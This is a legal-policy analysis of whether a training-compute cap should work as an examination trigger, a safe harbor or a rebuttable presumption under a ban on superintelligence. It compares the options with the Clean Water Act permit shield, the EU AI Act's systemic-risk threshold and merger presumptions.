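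On this view, a low total means only that a regulator had no special reason to examine the system. It is useful evidence until somebody does examine the system, and much weaker evidence after that, because tests measure capability more directly than training compute does. In the running case, the tests show that the model can do most of the laboratory's research. Learning that its training used 8×10^24 FLOP doesn't make that finding much less likely, although it might prompt a court to ask whether the tests were sound.

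Tests of a model's abilities might not be reliable either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that small changes in the wording of a test can alter a model's results considerably. It also reports Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer biology exam questions without being able to help a novice build a weapon. These problems are a reason to demand realistic tests, but they don't make total compute a better guide to what a system can do.

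Using compute only to decide which systems to examine reduces the harm from over-inclusion. It doesn't reduce under-inclusion unless the threshold is low or something else, such as an employee's report, can also lead to an examination.

### Starting low and lowering the cap regularly

Supporters of caps can reply that the failures described so far come from caps that are too high or out of date. If a cap starts far below the amount of compute at which systems become dangerous, and regulators keep lowering it, dangerous systems under the cap should be rare.

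Most treaty proposals start lower than domestic laws. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds of 10^23 FLOP from Tolga Bilge, 10^24 from Robert Trager and others, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. The lowest is 10^21, which Miotti and Wasil suggest to the countries that sign. They want those countries to meet at least once a year to reconsider it. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators may need to revise thresholds every couple of months.

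How often the cap is revised determines how much margin it needs. With a sixfold annual efficiency gain, a cap that is right in January is six times too high a year later, so a legislature that revises it annually has to start at a sixth of the level it wants. Regulators who revise it every two months need to start only about 26% below the intended level.

The cap's starting level matters more. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP today. Without revision, a cap of 10^25 would keep it out of reach for 15 months at the sixfold rate, a cap of 10^24 for about two and a half years, and a cap of 10^21 for more than six years. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about small runs, the lower caps would last even longer. But the 10^26 figure can only be a guess, and the overestimates that Kaplan reports suggest that a legislature relying on public figures would guess too high.

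The reply therefore seems right for a low cap but not for the 10^25 FLOP cap in the running case, which leaves little margin below models that already exist. A low cap would also forbid anyone to train models of a kind that people already use every day. More than 200 models had already passed 10^23 FLOP when *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* appeared, and the paper argues that a threshold that low is unwarranted because smaller general-purpose models had not posed extreme risks.

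It would also have to find much smaller training runs. A developer needs about 5,300 of Nvidia's A100 chips, running at full speed for ten weeks, to reach 10^25 FLOP, but only about 150 to reach 2.8×10^23, and fewer with newer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors must either monitor a large share of the world's computing hardware from the start or keep adding to what they monitor.

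## The cap as a safe harbor

A legislature may accept that a compute cap will let some dangerous systems through and still want staying under the cap to be enough to comply with the superintelligence ban. It could deem anyone who trains a system with no more than 10^25 FLOP to have complied. The developer in the running case would then win by proving that it used a total of 8×10^24 FLOP, regardless of the test results.

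American statutes that create a safe harbor seldom use the term. Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, finds it in the titles of only a handful of U.S. Code sections, but in the annotations to hundreds. Judges and agencies usually add the label later. A developer could therefore argue that a compute cap works as a safe harbor even if the statute never says so. But the argument would need some statutory wording that connects the cap to the ban, and a bare limit on training compute has none.

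### Which side of the line the law settles

*Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (Morse 2016) distinguishes two ways of adding a precise line to a vague standard. A safe harbor identifies conduct that complies with the standard, a sure shipwreck identifies conduct that violates it, and both leave all other conduct to be judged under the standard.

Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025) illustrates a safe harbor with lobbyists, who know that the government won't question them for spending up to $10 on food and drink for a public official. A $12 lunch may still be legal, though the lobbyist might have to justify it. A rule that made any lunch over $10 illegal would instead be a sure shipwreck. Under that rule, a $9 lunch given in exchange for a vote could still be a bribe.

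An ordinary compute cap is a sure shipwreck, meaning that exceeding it is always a violation but staying under it doesn't guarantee compliance. A developer that trains with 2×10^25 FLOP has broken a 10^25 cap, but one that trains with 8×10^24 can't tell from the cap whether it complies with the superintelligence ban. To protect the second developer, the legislature has to add a safe harbor. If it sets the safe harbor at the cap, the FLOP count decides every case about training, and the ban on superintelligence matters only for developers that have already exceeded the cap.

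The two figures don't have to match. A law could make training above 10^25 FLOP illegal, protect training below 10^23, and let courts apply the superintelligence ban to everything in between. *Case Law, Systematic Law, and a Very Modest Suggestion* recommends this general style of drafting, in which a vague default standard applies unless the facts match a case whose outcome the statute specifies. The developer in the running case would be in the middle range and would have no protection. (Aguirre's liability safe harbor leaves a similar gap below his cap.)

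A lower safe harbor would also shield fewer dangerous systems. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a dangerous model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would still need more than 10^23 for almost four years.

### How a safe harbor differs from similar rules

If the cap is the whole ban, the developer in the running case wins, as it would under a safe harbor, because the law has no other rule for it to violate. The two approaches differ when a developer exceeds the cap. Suppose another company trains with 1.2×10^25 FLOP and builds superintelligence. If the law contains only the cap, the company's offense is using 20% too much compute, and it would have committed the same offense if its model had turned out to be useless. If the law also bans superintelligence, the company has lost its safe harbor and is also liable for building superintelligence.

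A safe harbor must also specify whom or what it protects. If it protects the person who trained the model, a customer who buys a copy or a thief who steals one is still subject to the ban. If it protects the system, everyone who holds a copy is protected, including someone who uses it to design a more dangerous successor. Protecting the person who trained the model seems better suited to the usual purpose of a safe harbor, which is to protect people who followed the rules.

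An affirmative defense is one that the defendant has to raise and prove. J. J. Keller's *Effect of a permit* shows that federal water pollution rules contain both a safe harbor and an affirmative defense. For most kinds of pollution, following a permit "constitutes compliance" with the law, but for certain standards on sewage sludge it is an affirmative defense. Either can protect the defendant completely, but the difference may matter when records are missing. Suppose a cloud company has deleted two weeks of a developer's billing data. With an affirmative defense, the developer loses if it can't reconstruct its total compute. With a safe harbor, the legislature could instead require the prosecutor to prove that the developer exceeded the cap. Putting the burden on the developer would be sensible, because it controls the training run and can keep its own logs.

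An exemption from civil damages is much narrower. It would not stop a prosecution or an order to delete the model, the only threats the developer in the running case faces so far. The water pollution rule has nearly the opposite effect. It blocks enforcement of the federal statute, but the permit does not authorize injury to people or property or excuse violations of state or local law.

### The Clean Water Act's permit shield

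The Clean Water Act is the closest American parallel to a superintelligence ban with a compute safe harbor. The U.S. Code's *Effluent limitations* section makes it unlawful to discharge any pollutant except in compliance with the Act, which usually requires a permit. A later section contains a provision known as the permit shield, under which compliance with a permit "shall be deemed compliance" with the Act's main prohibitions. The shield applies to both government enforcement and lawsuits by private citizens. If a factory's permit allows 10 kilograms of a pollutant a day and the factory discharges 9, it is not liable under those prohibitions merely because the river is still dirty.

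In *City and County of San Francisco v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a permit could make its holder responsible for the quality of the water it discharges into. The pipes of San Francisco's Oceanside treatment plant, which serves about 250,000 people, carry both sewage and stormwater and overflow into the Pacific in heavy rain. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tried specific limits for years without stopping the overflows. When it renewed the permit in 2019, it added terms that forbade the city to contribute to a violation of any applicable water quality standard or to create pollution, contamination or nuisance as California law defines them.

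The city could follow every specific instruction in the permit and still break these terms if the water was too dirty. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Brief of Petitioner* (2024) argued that the terms undermined the permit shield by depriving permit holders of certainty.

The Court ruled 5–4 for the city. Justice Alito's majority opinion began with the text of the Act, which lets the EPA impose "any more stringent limitation" needed to meet water quality standards. The majority read "limitation" to mean a restriction that comes from outside. The Federalist Society's *Textualism, the Clean Water Act, and San Francisco v. EPA* quotes the central step of the argument, which is that if a permit only specifies a result, the holder has to devise its own plan for reaching it, so the restriction comes from the holder and not from the agency.

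Alito also relied on history. The federal law before the Act targeted polluters after the water was dirty, and officials struggled to prove how much each one had contributed. In 1972 Congress replaced that system with permits that specified in advance what polluters could discharge. The majority concluded that the EPA could not restore the old approach through the wording of a permit.

The third part of the argument concerned how the statute works as a whole. According to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), Alito noted that changes in water quality can take months to detect, while penalties can reach $25,000 a day. At that rate, a city that learned of a violation after 180 days could already owe $4.5 million. Other polluters might have caused part of the problem. A permit holder could do everything the agency specified and still face "crushing penalties", a phrase from the opinion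 quoted in Bloomberg Law's *High Court Rejects EPA Sewage Permits in San Francisco Win*.

Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had misread the word "limitation", since people often impose limitations by stating a result and leaving others to work out how to achieve it. On her reading, Congress used specific discharge limits to deal with most pollution and kept the broader provision for "any residual risk" that the water would still fall below standard. That risk was real in San Francisco, where the specific limits had not kept toilet paper out of Mission Creek. If a permit term was too vague, or made one polluter responsible for another's waste, the permit holder could challenge it as arbitrary. Barrett also warned that the EPA might delay or deny permits if it could no longer set limits by stating the required result.

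The ruling still lets the EPA require a permit holder to follow specified practices. SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* records that eight of the nine justices joined the part rejecting the city's broader argument, which would have confined the agency to limits on the discharge itself. In April 2025 the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that had originally ruled against the city, struck the two terms from the permit.

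Similar terms remain in other permits, and private groups are still suing over them. *Did CCSF Actually Change Anything?* (Jansma, 2026) describes a trial judge's decision to allow such a suit against the city of Sunnyvale. The judge reasoned that the Supreme Court had decided what the EPA may put into a permit, not what citizens may enforce once a term is there. Jansma, who defends companies in such cases, expects an appeal. A developer would want its safe harbor to expressly cover private lawsuits and override any conflicting term in its license.

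### How far the parallel carries over

The decision would not stop Congress from banning an outcome. The Court decided what an agency could do under one statute, whereas the precursor ban in S. 5493 would be part of the statute itself. The ruling would matter more if Congress let an agency impose "limitations" on training runs and deemed license holders compliant. If the agency then added a license term forbidding any system that comes close to superintelligence, a developer could argue, with good support from the majority opinion, that the term specifies only a result. An instruction to pause after every 10^24 FLOP and run a specified test would be much safer legally, because the agency would be telling the developer what to do.

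The majority's fairness argument is weaker for AI. According to Inside Climate News' *Supreme Court Puts Another Limit on the EPA’s Ability to Protect Water*, San Francisco objected to being punished for things beyond its control, since many other factors affect a shared body of water. An AI developer chooses its own data and training methods, and other developers can't add abilities to a model on its servers. The model may still surprise its developer, but the developer can test it within weeks and turn it off, whereas a city can't recover sewage from the ocean.

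The EPA writes a permit for a particular plant and can take the condition of the local water into account. A national compute cap applies to every developer, so the safe harbor may protect a model that no official has examined. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is closer to a permit system, because officials must approve large runs before they begin.

The majority assumed that the EPA could work out what each polluter must do to keep the water clean. Nobody can yet give an AI developer a list of steps that would reliably keep a model far from superintelligence, and a FLOP limit is a poor substitute for such a list. That makes Barrett's point about residual risk more persuasive for AI than it was for sewage, where regulators have decades of experience with the pollutants they limit.

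The permit shield also has an exception for standards on toxic pollutants that injure human health, where Congress thought the danger was greatest. A legislature that copied this exception could protect developers under the cap except when a system has a listed precursor capability, and the developer in the running case would lose. The shield applies only to specified kinds of enforcement, and the EPA's power to seek emergency orders comes from a different section. The legislature could likewise rule out prison and fines for a compliant developer but still let a court order it to shut the model down.

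### Notice and cheap verification

The first argument for a safe harbor is notice. A developer can plan its FLOP total in advance, but not its model's abilities. When the penalty may be 20 years in prison, people should be able to find out beforehand what they are allowed to do. *Rules versus Standards* argues more generally that a fixed rule lets firms know the final law from the start, so they do neither too much nor too little to comply.

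This is a good reason not to punish the developer for the training run, but a much weaker reason to protect what it does after the tests, because by then it knows that the model can automate most of its research. A legislature could still give developers notice through a safe harbor that covers training and expires, say, 30 days after the developer learns of a precursor capability. That would give the developer time to report the model and stop using it.

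Supporters can also point out that a FLOP total is much easier to verify than a capability. Researchers have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, for example. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, Khan (2026) argues that a duty to monitor recursive self-improvement can't bind anyone until there is an agreed measure. A prosecutor trying to prove that a model does "most" of a laboratory's research would run into the same problem.

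But the count is easy only when the total is far from the cap. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) observe in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that companies can usually tell whether a threshold covers them when they are an order of magnitude away from it. The developer in the running case is at four-fifths of the cap, close enough for lawyers to argue over what the total should include. Because a complete defense would depend on the answer, both sides would have good reason to pay for experts.

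Easy verification is also mainly a reason not to require tests of every small model. In the running case, someone has already done the tests. Ignoring the results would avoid arguing about them in court, but that benefit is small compared with the possible harm from a system close to superintelligence.

### Investment and the warnings against liability shields

A developer has to reserve chips and raise money long before it has a model to sell. If a court may later declare the model illegal because it turned out to be too capable, investors will demand a higher return or put their money elsewhere. Some of the projects they avoid will be harmless. This concern is strongest when the statute defines the forbidden capabilities vaguely, because then even the maker of an ordinary coding assistant can't be sure its product is legal.

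Better definitions would reduce that uncertainty without protecting dangerous models. Not all lost investment is harmful, either. A superintelligence ban is supposed to discourage people from funding systems that come close to superintelligence, so a safe harbor that reassures those investors works against it.

In comments for the Institute for Law & AI on a draft report about AI policy in California, Weil and Arnold call safe harbors from ordinary liability "a risky bet" while the size of the risks is unknown and nobody has identified robust precautions. They worry mainly that a protected company has much less reason to take any precaution the law does not expressly require. A compute cap requires only that the training run stay small. A developer could skip safety tests, give the model unrestricted internet access and leave copies poorly guarded, and still qualify for the safe harbor.

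Weil and colleagues prefer to let a company present its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which a court can weigh against other evidence. They are writing about damages lawsuits and proposals to grant immunity in return for fairly light duties, such as publishing reports and allowing outside evaluations. Their warning therefore has less force against a safe harbor that blocks only criminal prosecution, but it applies fully to one that also blocks lawsuits for damages. A cap is an even lighter duty than evaluations for a developer that never wanted to train a larger model.

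OpenAI's June 2026 framework also opposes "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms. Khan calls this a stance rather than a standard. To put it into practice, a legislature would have to decide what level of care companies owe, who can sue them, and whether obeying the framework is a safe harbor or only evidence of due care. A legislature would face the same choices with a compute cap. A clause that only rejected blanket protection would leave a court free to give the developer's 8×10^24 FLOP a great deal of weight or almost none.

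Khan also points out that liability after a catastrophe does not undo it. *Rules versus Standards* adds that the threat of damages fails to deter a company that could not pay for the harm it caused. So removing a liability shield restores some of the incentive to be careful, but not enough for the worst cases. These limits are a stronger argument for keeping the power to stop a compliant developer than for relying on lawsuits.

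Protecting investors from the usual legal consequences can make a market more dangerous, as the repo safe harbors in US bankruptcy law show. The law normally makes lenders wait to collect when a borrower fails, but it exempts lenders in the repo market, where firms borrow cash for short periods against securities. *Rolling Back the Repo Safe Harbors* (Roe 2014) argues that these exemptions were an unwise attempt to regulate liquidity and systemic risk, and that they largely backfired during the financial crisis. The comparison with a compute cap is loose, because a repo lender isn't claiming to have obeyed a safety limit.

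### Equal treatment

Under a safe harbor, two developers with the same FLOP total get the same legal result. A prosecutor can't target an unpopular company by hiring evaluators likely to find its model too capable. Smaller companies may benefit most, since they can count operations but may not be able to afford a long dispute over test methods.

Models trained with equal compute aren't necessarily equally dangerous. Suppose two companies each use 8×10^24 FLOP, one for a model that automates AI research and the other for a mediocre chatbot. A safe harbor would protect both, but a third company that trained an equally mediocre chatbot with 1.1×10^25 FLOP would exceed the cap. A rule based on capability would treat the two chatbots alike and the research model differently, which is fairer if the purpose of the law is to prevent superintelligence. An independent body that chose the tests and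 applied them to every company would address the risk of selective prosecution better than a safe harbor would.

A safe harbor set below the cap could also hurt developers who fall outside the safe harbor but have done nothing illegal. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, argues that this is especially likely when intermediaries apply the rule. In an example described by Texas Law, the Texas Education Agency told school districts in 2004 that they would not raise an audit flag if special education students made up no more than 8.5% of enrollment. Districts were free to go higher, but over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. The agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

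Cloud companies might behave like the Texas school districts. With a safe harbor at 10^23 FLOP and a cap at 10^25, a university could lawfully train a harmless climate model at 5×10^23, but a cloud company might refuse to rent it the chips for fear of legal trouble. The legislature could reduce this problem by protecting cloud companies that serve customers between the two thresholds, if the companies keep records and report signs of danger.

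### When the legislature lowers the cap

A safe harbor is supposed to let people rely on a number, but a compute cap has to fall as algorithms improve. Suppose the legislature lowers the cap from 10^25 to 2.8×10^23 FLOP after two years to offset a sixfold annual gain in efficiency. The model in the running case, trained before the change, would be far over the limit.

In the United States, the developer could not go to prison for the original training run. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, and courts apply that rule to laws that take away a defense available when the defendant acted. But a new law can cover possessing or running the model after the change, because that is new conduct. How to treat a developer who relied on the old cap is therefore more a question of policy than of constitutional law.

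When a legislature changes the cap, it can protect existing models permanently (grandfathering), delay the new limit for a notice period, or withdraw the safe harbor prospectively, so that only conduct before the change stays protected. The table applies each option to a model trained under the old cap.

| Transition rule | The finished training run | Using the model after the change | A new run of 8×10^24 FLOP |
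|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | Protected | Protected indefinitely | Illegal at once |
| Notice period of 180 days | Protected | Protected for 180 days | Legal if finished within 180 days |
| Prospective withdrawal | Protected | Subject to the superintelligence ban at once | Illegal at once |

Grandfathering gives the developer the most certainty but is hard to justify under a superintelligence ban. It would preserve the models that had led the legislature to lower the cap. It would also give their owners a lasting advantage, since no competitor could lawfully train with as much compute. Companies that expected grandfathering would have reason to finish large training runs before each reduction. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) treats relief from legal change as a matter of incentives and who bears the risk. On both counts, a company that makes surprisingly capable models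 seems better placed than the public to prepare for a lower cap.

A narrower version would be easier to defend. The legislature could let companies keep ordinary models that exceed the new cap if the models pass an evaluation and nobody trains them further. This would spare thousands of customers from losing a harmless product because the cap changed after they bought it. The model in the running case would fail the evaluation.

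Notice periods help companies in the middle of a run, but they can easily be too long. The Clean Water Act, which took effect in October 1972, gave many existing polluters 180 days to apply for a permit and did not treat their discharges as violations if they applied in time. In 180 days the developer could complete two more ten-week runs at the old scale, and efficiency would improve about 2.4 times at a sixfold annual rate. A ten-week period would be long enough to finish a run that had just begun, and efficiency would improve about 1.4 times. Better still, the law could let companies finish runs that were under way on the day of the announcement and forbid new ones from that day.

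In 1972 Congress also protected polluters whose applications were pending. Until the end of 1974, their discharges were not violations unless the applicant had caused the delay by failing to provide information. An AI law could similarly protect a developer that submitted its model for evaluation and handed over the necessary data. But a slow agency would then leave a dangerous model in use. Khan criticizes OpenAI's framework because it would let a company release a model whenever the evaluator missed its deadline. She suggests a limited extension instead. For a model already known to have a precursor capability, the developer could keep the files during the review but not run them.

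Prospective withdrawal is closest to how the permit shield normally works. Compliance with a permit protects the holder during the permit's term, though the agency can modify or terminate the permit early for specified causes, according to the J. J. Keller page. The New Republic describes this protection as sparing permit holders from short-term regulatory changes, but the protection doesn't entitle them to the same limits forever. The U.S. Code generally forbids renewing a permit with looser limits, with exceptions for cases such as important new information, so a polluter can expect its limits to become stricter.

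Under this arrangement, the developer would not be punished for training the model but would have no permanent right to run it. This is reasonably fair, because the company decided to train the model under the old rule and can decide about its use under the new one. The company would lose much of what it spent, and might ask for compensation if the government ordered it to destroy the model. A legislature could pay some of the cost to encourage companies to report dangerous models promptly, though large payments would reward them for building such models.

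### Who can change the number

How much a developer can reasonably rely on a cap also depends on who can lower it. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to amend its compute thresholds. A superintelligence ban could give a national agency the same power. Developers would then know from the statute that the cap could change, so a company that trained close to it would have weak grounds for complaint if the agency lowered it.

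Khan notes that binding rules from American agencies normally require public notice, a chance to comment and a reasoned explanation for each change. These steps give companies time to plan and make it harder for the largest ones to influence the cap in private. They also take time, so an agency would have to base a lower cap on the technology it expects when the cap takes effect.

Weil and colleagues recommend reviews at fixed intervals, with set procedures and a clause that limits the agency to the law's purpose. The clause might let the agency lower the cap only as far as necessary to prevent the development of systems with listed precursor capabilities. That would ease some fears that officials will use a superintelligence ban to regulate ordinary chatbots. Weil and colleagues say the final version of SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, had no way to update its scope except to adjust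 for inflation.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would leave decisions about permanent oversight to Congress. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in an Energy Department testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight and would have to update the recommendation at least once a year. The recommendation would have to include measures to keep the rules effective as algorithms become more efficient, but Congress would have to enact those measures.

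If Congress handled a compute cap this way, developers could rely more on the number, since changing it would take a majority in both houses and usually the President's signature. But the public would bear the risk of delay. If two years passed between a recommendation and a new statute, algorithms would keep improving, and a conclusive safe harbor would protect whatever developers built in the meantime. One compromise would let an agency lower the cap by rule but require an act of Congress to raise it.

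## The cap as a rebuttable presumption

A legislature that finds a conclusive safe harbor too generous could instead create a rebuttable presumption of compliance with the superintelligence ban for any developer that proves it stayed within a cap of, say, 10^25 FLOP. The developer in the running case would prove its total of 8×10^24 FLOP and win if the government offered no contrary evidence. But the government has the test results, so the outcome depends on how much evidence is needed to rebut the presumption.

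### Two burdens of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer enough evidence for a reasonable judge or jury to find in one's favor. A party that doesn't meet this burden loses at once. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if both sides have offered evidence and the court remains undecided. In most civil cases the plaintiff has this burden and must show that its claim is more likely true than not.

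A presumption shifts the burden of production, but legal scholars have long disagreed about whether it should also shift the burden of persuasion. For example, the law traditionally presumes that a properly mailed letter arrived. Suppose the addressee testifies that it never came. James Bradley Thayer, who published a treatise on evidence in 1898, held that this testimony ends the presumption, and the jury decides as if there had never been one. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. The mailing is still evidence, and the jury may find it more convincing than the denial. Edmund Morgan, a later Harvard professor, thought that Thayer's view made presumptions too weak, and that the addressee should have to persuade the jury that the letter probably did not arrive.

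American law uses both approaches. In federal civil cases, a presumption under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence shifts only the burden of production unless a statute provides otherwise, which is close to Thayer's view. California's Evidence Code has one class of presumptions that follows Thayer and another that follows Morgan. If Congress told courts to "presume" compliance and added nothing else, they would probably shift only the burden of production.

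Suppose the government sues for an order to delete the model. On Thayer's view, one credible evaluation would end the presumption, and the compute total would remain in the case as ordinary evidence. On Morgan's view, the government would have to persuade the judge that the developer came too close to superintelligence. A government that brings a lawsuit normally has to do that anyway, so a bare presumption in the developer's favor would change very little.

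The legislature could strengthen the presumption by requiring clear and convincing evidence to rebut it, a standard between the ordinary civil one and the criminal one. It could also specify what counts as a rebuttal, such as a positive result from a laboratory the developer did not choose. Even a bare presumption would help a developer that has the burden of proof. If a company had to show a licensing agency that its model was far from superintelligence, a low FLOP total could be enough until the agency found evidence to the contrary.

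The strength of the evidence needed to rebut the presumption could also depend on what order the government seeks. A judge might order the developer to switch the model off for 30 days based on one worrying test, because the developer can switch it back on if the test was wrong. An order to delete the model permanently should require stronger evidence.

### Presumptions below the cap and above it

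A legislature can presume that systems trained under the cap are lawful, that systems trained over it are unlawful, or both. People often confuse the two presumptions. If a statute presumes only that systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are dangerous, a developer that uses 8×10^24 FLOP avoids that presumption, but its system isn't presumed lawful.

| What the statute presumes | Developer at 8×10^24 FLOP | Developer at 1.2×10^25 FLOP |
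|---|---|---|
| Systems under the cap are lawful | The government must bring evidence | No presumption either way |
| Systems over the cap are unlawful | No presumption either way | The developer must bring evidence |
| Both | The government must bring evidence | The developer must bring evidence |

A presumption against systems above the line also makes the cap less strict. An ordinary cap forbids a mediocre chatbot trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP, but under a presumption its developer could keep it by showing that it is mediocre. This would reduce over-inclusion but create a dispute about the capabilities of each large model.

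If both presumptions use the same number, a 1% difference in compute could decide who has to prove what. A legislature could avoid this by using two numbers with a gap between them where neither presumption applies, as with a safe harbor set below the cap.

### How the EU AI Act's presumption works

The EU's compute threshold creates a presumption against developers who exceed it. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model counts as a model "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

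High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says this level will change as capabilities increase. A model that matches the most advanced models in one year may be well behind them two years later, even though its FLOP total is the same.

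Suppose the developer had planned a run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before a large run begins, so the notice may be due before training ends. The notice includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of the method used.

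With the notice, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. According to the guidelines, the developer should include actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding other relevant information, such as the model's architecture, parameter count and expected tools. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the case is easier to make for a model at 1.2×10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^26.

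The Commission then decides whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. This demanding test requires much more than it would take to burst Thayer's bubble. Article 52 also requires the Commission to reject the arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the developer could not demonstrate that its model lacks systemic risks. In effect, the developer seems to bear the burden of persuasion, as Morgan would have wanted.

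Safeguards do not rebut the presumption. If a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but a filter blocks such questions, the Commission still treats the model as having that capability, though the filter can help the developer meet its duty to reduce the risk. A superintelligence ban would need the same rule, because someone who steals the model's files can remove the filter.

Making an argument does not suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. Before the Commission rejects an argument, the developer can see the draft decision, respond to it and consult the file.

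### A model below the EU's line

At 8×10^24 FLOP, the developer does not have to notify the Commission, but it should keep tracking its compute in case later training takes the model over the threshold. Staying below the threshold does not give it a safe harbor, because the Commission can still designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, a law firm's copy of Annex XIII to the Act, lists seven criteria for designation. They are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark and evaluation results (including the model's autonomy and access to tools), reach among businesses, and the number of registered end users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least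 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

The low compute total would count for the developer under one of these criteria, while the test results and the model's autonomy would count against it under another. The annex assigns no weights to the criteria. If the model matches the most advanced ones at AI research, the Commission would have a good basis for designating it. The developer could not ask for a reassessment until at least six months after the designation, and would then have to give detailed reasons that had arisen since.

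But the Act may not apply while the developer keeps the model in its own laboratory. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A superintelligence ban that copied the EU's presumption would have to drop this exclusion, since a model that automates AI research can be dangerous before anyone sells it. The precursor ban in S. 5493 covers internal use.

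The Commission's guidelines use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as something closer to a presumption that can be rebutted in either direction. A model above it that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose, and a model below it normally does not. For example, a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can do little else. A model below 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

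The EU's approach carries over imperfectly to a ban. Under EU rules, a mistaken classification means extra evaluations, incident reports and security measures. Under a superintelligence ban, a developer that failed to meet the "manifestly" test could lose its model. That is a reason to accept somewhat weaker evidence from developers above the cap, or to let them keep the model, switched off, while they collect more evidence.

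### Enforcement in late 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the consolidated text of July 27 shows no changes to Article 51 or 52. The larger change came on August 2, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

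The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their special duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels matter most for models below the threshold, which the Commission has to learn about before it can designate them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it is unlikely to find many such models without help.

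The 10^25 figure had not changed by July 2026. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported both revising it and adding a rebuttal mechanism (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a decision, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

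LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but de-prioritized work on the criteria for systemic risk. A higher threshold would leave more models outside the presumption, so the Commission would have to rely more on designation and would have a greater need for clear criteria.

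### The presumption against large mergers

American merger law has used a numerical presumption for over 60 years. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a merger that would have given one bank at least 30% of the local market. It held that a merger producing such a large share and a significant increase in concentration is presumptively illegal, because courts could otherwise struggle with economic predictions. The companies can still try to show that the merger won't harm competition.

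The federal agencies also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, the presumption applies if a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800.

PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far*, a critique of the draft guidelines, gives the example of a market with shares of 25, 20, 16, 14, 10, 8 and 7%. The squares of these shares add up to 1,690. If the two smallest companies merge, 15², or 225, replaces 64 and 49, and the index rises by 112 points to 1,802. The presumption therefore barely applies to this merger, which creates a company with 15% of the market. *Two Bridges Too Far* argues that neither experience nor economics shows such a merger to be harmful.

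Cravath's *Merger Guidelines Issued by FTC and DOJ* points out that the further a merger exceeds the thresholds, the stronger the evidence needed to rebut the presumption. A compute presumption could have a similar sliding scale. A developer at 10^22 FLOP would lose its protection only if the government had very strong evidence, while moderate evidence might be enough at 9×10^24. The developer in the running case would have a fairly weak presumption, because it used four-fifths of the cap. A sliding scale also gives the two sides less reason to dispute whether a total was slightly above or below the cap.

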